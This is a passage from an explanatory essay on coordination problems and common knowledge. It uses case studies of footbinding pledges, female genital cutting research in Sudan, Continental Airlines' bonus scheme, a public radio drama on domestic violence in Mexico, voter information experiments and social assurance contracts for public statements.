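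The reformers also told people that no other country bound women's feet, and explained the harm footbinding did. Families who believed this would have been willing to stop with fewer others joining them, which lowers both the critical number and the tipping point. But if nobody else stopped, they would still have kept binding their daughters' feet, so a campaign could persuade many families before any of them stopped.

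The speed of the change fits this account. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919, according to figures Mackie cites. Mackie thinks general modernisation was too slow to explain this. Footbinding ended in the cities mostly between 1895 and 1912, but parents still arranged 54 per cent of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938.

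It is less clear that the pledges caused the change. The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose research Mackie discusses in a footnote, interviewed people about footbinding, and almost none remembered hearing propaganda against it. Gates found that binding was more common where girls could work with bound feet, for example by making textiles at home, and argued that it declined when factory goods replaced what they made. If so, families stopped because their payoffs changed. Mackie replies that the associations may have influenced rural families indirectly, through the elite. The new Nationalist government also banned footbinding in 1912, and the ban succeeded in many places. Even the pledges did more than provide information, because a family that broke a public promise lost honour.

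### The dispute over female genital cutting

Mackie proposed using the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The evidence included a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 per cent thought people should abandon the practice, yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have their own daughters cut. In a later chapter, Mackie reported that villages in Senegal had come up with similar pledges without knowing about the theory, beginning with a successful one in Malicounda. Development agencies now spend millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this reasoning, and many of these programmes end with families publicly declaring that they will stop the practice.

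Efferson, Vogt and colleagues set out and tested a simple version of the model in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Suppose a successful marriage adds 10 to a family's payoff, cutting a daughter subtracts 4, and families marry only if they follow the same practice. Each family gets 6 if all cut and 10 if none do, but a family that stops alone gets 0. Once more than 30 per cent of families have stopped, the rest do better by stopping too. The model therefore predicts that nearly all families in a community will cut their daughters or nearly none will.

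The researchers studied about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira in 2013. Parents may not say truthfully whether their daughters have been cut, so doctors asked the girls during a routine medical examination, and photographers took pictures of their feet. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The estimated cutting rate was 100 per cent in one community and between 0 and 100 per cent in the other 44, with no gap separating high rates from low ones.

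A mixed community could still fit the model if it contained separate groups of families that married only among themselves. Efferson and colleagues therefore tested 2,260 adults for unconscious associations with cut and uncut girls. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one. The researchers conclude that the simple model cannot be right for these communities. They allow that marriage prospects may still matter, because every community had some families who said they would refuse a marriage over cutting.

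A researcher interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point*, who used data on five generations of women, found that households differ in how many others must stop before they will. Suppose 30 per cent of families would stop whatever others did, and the rest would stop only if at least half had done so. The community would stay at 30 per cent, although most families would be waiting for others. Mixed rates are therefore inconsistent with the simple model, but they could still reflect another kind of coordination problem.

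The reasons for cutting also vary from place to place. In Senegal and the Gambia, most people interviewed for *The role of older women in contesting norms* insisted that cutting was not a condition of marriage, and the researchers concluded that pressure among women sustained the practice. Somali women in *I just wanted to be like everyone else…* described marriage as a strong motive. Families in Somalia have also moved towards a milder form of cutting. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021) analyses this form as either a step towards stopping or a new norm that could last.

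Sonja Vogt suggests in a University of Zurich summary of the Sudanese study that if families differ a lot, a public declaration may attract mainly those who already wanted to stop. But the study did not test any declarations, and Charles Efferson says in an article by Rasha Dewedar that the study cannot show whether one kind of programme works better than another.

### Continental Airlines

In 1994, Continental Airlines was close to its third bankruptcy. INSEAD's *Continental Airlines* (2009), a business-school case study, describes how the airline's chief executive, Gordon Bethune, set out to make flights more punctual with staff who were cynical and demotivated. From February 1995, the company promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees a bonus for every month that it met a company-wide performance goal.

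Punctuality resembles the minimum-effort game, since a plane leaves late if any one of the groups that prepare it is late. A group that worked hard while others didn't would gain nothing and lose only its extra effort. But everyone working hard may not have been every worker's favourite outcome, because one person among 35,000 could hardly affect whether the company met its goal, and someone who did less would get the same bonus as everyone else.

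Knez and Simester nevertheless present evidence that the airline's bonus scheme improved performance in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2001). They compared airports where workers could earn the bonus with airports where they could not, as an earlier version of the paper (2000) describes. A change that affected the whole company equally, such as new management, would not explain a difference between the two groups.

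Knez and Simester suggest that the scheme worked because employees belonged to small, independent groups whose members monitored one another. If so, employees had less incentive to hold back, because colleagues would notice. The company also shared more information. According to AirlineGeeks' *The Continental Turnaround*, it put up bulletin boards with company news and promised to answer employees' suggestions within 48 hours. The bonus changed the payoffs and probably also what employees expected of each other. The comparison between airports cannot separate these effects, so the case is weak evidence that common knowledge of a goal is enough by itself.

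Continental's bonus and the campaign against footbinding also became well known because they succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of airlines that announced a bonus and failed anyway, or of pledge associations that never reached the critical number. If 5 out of 100 such efforts worked and people wrote about only those 5, public announcements and pledges would look far more reliable than they are.

### A radio drama heard in private or in public

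Field experiments reduce this problem because researchers choose where to test an idea before they know whether it will work. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2019) tested the effect of publicity itself in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. With UNESCO, Arias arranged for a 57-minute audio drama about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent.

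The village loudspeaker broadcast the drama once. Because of the steep terrain, only part of the village could hear it clearly. In that part, the researchers invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria by the town hall. In the rest of the village, they gave randomly chosen households the drama on a CD, without mentioning other listeners. Over the next few days, they surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

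The table compares each group with people who were outside the loudspeaker's reach and received no CD. The first three rows are in standard deviations, and the others are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Private CD | Loudspeaker only | Invited to the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says violence against women is common in the village | −0.10 | 0.42* | 0.29 |
| Thinks the community sees it as a serious problem | −0.14 | 0.43* | 0.63* |
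| Expects men in the next generation to be less violent | 0.17 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Would teach a child that men share responsibility for housework | −6 | 3 | 9 |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | −4 | 10 | 14* |
| Signed a petition for a support group | −3 | 1 | 16* |

Asterisks mark results that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. The CD had no clear effect on any outcome. The public broadcast made people more likely to think that their neighbours took violence seriously, and those invited to the meeting were also more willing to act. Arias found that a combined index of all six outcomes was 0.39 to 0.50 standard deviations higher for the meeting than for the CD, depending on the statistical controls.

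The comparison between public and private listening is less secure because terrain, not random assignment, determined who could hear the loudspeaker. People in the two parts of the village had similar recorded characteristics, and the results were much the same among households within 300 metres of the town hall, but the two groups could have differed in unmeasured ways. Only about one in four invited households came to the meeting, although others listened from outside or at home. The invitation also told people that others would be listening, so it may have influenced even those who stayed away.

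In a coordination dilemma everyone wants the same outcome, but here violent husbands had something to lose. People who spoke out had no protection except the hope that others would support them. Publicity also seems to have made people more pessimistic about the next generation. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made people more aware of how common violence was, or led them to fear a backlash. The survey measured mainly what people said, and some may have given the answers they thought others now expected. Such answers would still reflect a change in the norm, but they would not show that men had become less violent.

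### Information for voters

Voters who want to remove a poorly performing politician also have to act together. *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?* (Gottlieb, 2012) argues that people who underestimate what their government can do will tolerate poor performance. In an experiment covering 95 localities in Mali, randomly chosen villages received a civics course on what local government could and should do. A village can't change an election result by itself, so if its neighbours expect nothing better, its voters may see little point in voting on performance.

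In survey experiments with 5,560 people, those in villages that had received the course were more likely to say they would vote based on performance and punish poor performers. The course also made villagers more likely to challenge their leaders at a town hall meeting. Gottlieb reports that it worked better when most of the villages in a locality received it, as one would expect if voters care what others will do. But teaching more villages also means more voters have heard the message, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what people knew about each other.

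Some of the course's effects were harmful. Politicians seem to have become less open, at least at first. Gottlieb (2014), in *Why women participate less in civic activity*, found that the course increased men's participation in civic life but reduced women's. Women in these villages were traditionally unwelcome in public affairs, and the course drew more attention to those who took part.

An experiment in Benin fits the idea that voters need to expect support from others. In *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*, Adida, Gottlieb, Kramon and colleagues gave voters information about their legislators' performance. Voters rewarded good performance only when the information reached much of the electoral district and came with a message about why performance mattered. Otherwise, good news about incumbents lowered their share of the vote.

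### Protest and public ceremonies

Supporters of a protest may agree that a large one would be best, but the government and its allies disagree and can punish those who turn up first. Early participants are safe only if there are many of them.

Michael Chwe, who devised the model of four would-be rebels talking to their neighbours, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate. A ceremony may tell people nothing new, but everyone there can see that the others are watching too. Chwe applied the same reasoning to television commercials and to meetings where people sit in a circle and can see one another.

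In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) ran an online test of Chwe's model of protest with 165 people. Each person was in a group with four computer players but did not know they were computers. Staying out paid 50 units, while joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing if they didn't. Some participants needed at least one other player to join, and some at least three. The computer players always followed Chwe's theory.

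In one version, participants had a link to all four other players and could see how many others each of them needed. Some participants also saw that everyone else was linked in the same way, which made this information common knowledge. The theory predicts that those who needed three others would join only when the information was common knowledge. Between 61 and 79 per cent of them joined when it was, and between 59 and 79 per cent when it wasn't, depending on how many others the rest of the group needed. Participants seem to have assumed that the others knew what they knew. Liddell and DeDeo (2015) call this the egoist rule in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, a simulation study of Chwe's model.

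Among participants who needed only one other person, but could see that all four other players needed three, 86 per cent joined when they did not know the full network and nobody could send messages. When players could tell one another whether they planned to join, only 18 per cent joined, after the computer players truthfully said that they would stay out. Communication raised participation in some versions and lowered it in others, which shows that it can reveal a lack of support as well as create confidence. It had these effects by telling people what the others would do, rather than by adding another level of knowledge about what they knew.

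Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the high rate of joining without messages to unrealistic optimism, which seems too harsh because joining was worthwhile even with a one-third chance of success. If each of four strangers is as likely to join as not, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will and a 31 per cent chance that at least three will. Someone who needed one other person therefore had good reason to join, and someone who needed three was just under the threshold. Protesters can lose far more than 50 units, so the experiment may overstate how readily people would act without assurance.

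### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

An assurance contract protects the first people to commit, because each person's promise to take part binds only if enough others make it too. Refunds in crowdfunding and in threshold public goods experiments use the same idea.

An enforceable contract that commits two players to join if both sign, and to play safe otherwise, would remove the main risk in the 7-or-10 stag hunt.

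| Own choice | The other signs | The other does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 7 |
| Do not sign | 7 | 7 |

Signing is never worse than not signing, so a player no longer needs to be 70 per cent sure of the other. If signing costs 0.30, a 10 per cent chance that the other will sign is enough. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed also paying a bonus to those who pledge if the project fails to attract enough support. In this example, any bonus above 0.30 would make signing the better choice whatever the other player did. Because these contracts change the payoffs, their success would not show that common knowledge of the best outcome is enough without them.

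Unlike money, anonymity cannot be returned to a person who has criticised an employer. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, therefore proposes a contract for public statements. An administrator collects signatures in private and publishes all the names at once if enough people sign, for example 200. Otherwise, the administrator destroys the list. An earlier version of the paper appeared in April 2026 as *From Pluralistic Ignorance to Common Knowledge with Social Assurance Contracts*. Pluralistic ignorance means that people misjudge what others privately think. In the later version, Cashman distinguishes this from the main problem, which is that people may be unwilling to speak first even when they know that many others agree with them.

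*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives the example of an open letter that one person has already signed. Four others agree with it, but the first wants to appear only on a list of at least two names, the second on a list of at least three, and the third and fourth on a list of at least five, counting their own. The first signs, and then the second. The letter now has three names, and neither of the remaining two will sign, because one more signature would make only four. If they signed together, the list would reach five names and both would be content.

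Those last two are in a stag hunt. A poll could show them that five people support the letter, but neither would know whether the other would sign. Asking both to sign at noon would not help either, because one might back out. The contract collects both signatures before publishing either, so neither signer is left exposed on a list of four. Anyone who needs six names could then sign openly.

The advantage may be small. In an example in *Conditional Disclosure*, Cashman rates how favourable conditions are on a numerical scale, and people speak openly once conditions reach 0.643 but sign the contract at 0.618. The gain depends on how much of a burden signing is, because people bear that burden even if the list never appears. It also depends on having enough committed people, who would sign in any case, to reach the target when conditions are good. Without them, everyone may expect the contract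 to fail and so not sign.

Signers also have to trust the administrator. An employer could set up a fake contract to collect the names of its critics, or opponents could sign and then withdraw their support as soon as the list appeared. Protests also don't always become more attractive as they grow. Cashman cites evidence from Hong Kong, by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, that people can treat others' participation as a substitute for their own, which makes them less inclined to turn out when they expect others to go.

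Both papers are theoretical, but an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, which Cashman describes, supports some of their assumptions. University students voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports. Linking names to votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views. When students could choose what share of others had to agree before their own vote became public, their willingness to be identified depended on that share. But votes counted as agreement even if they stayed secret, so the experiment did not test whether a contract can assemble a group willing to appear in public together.
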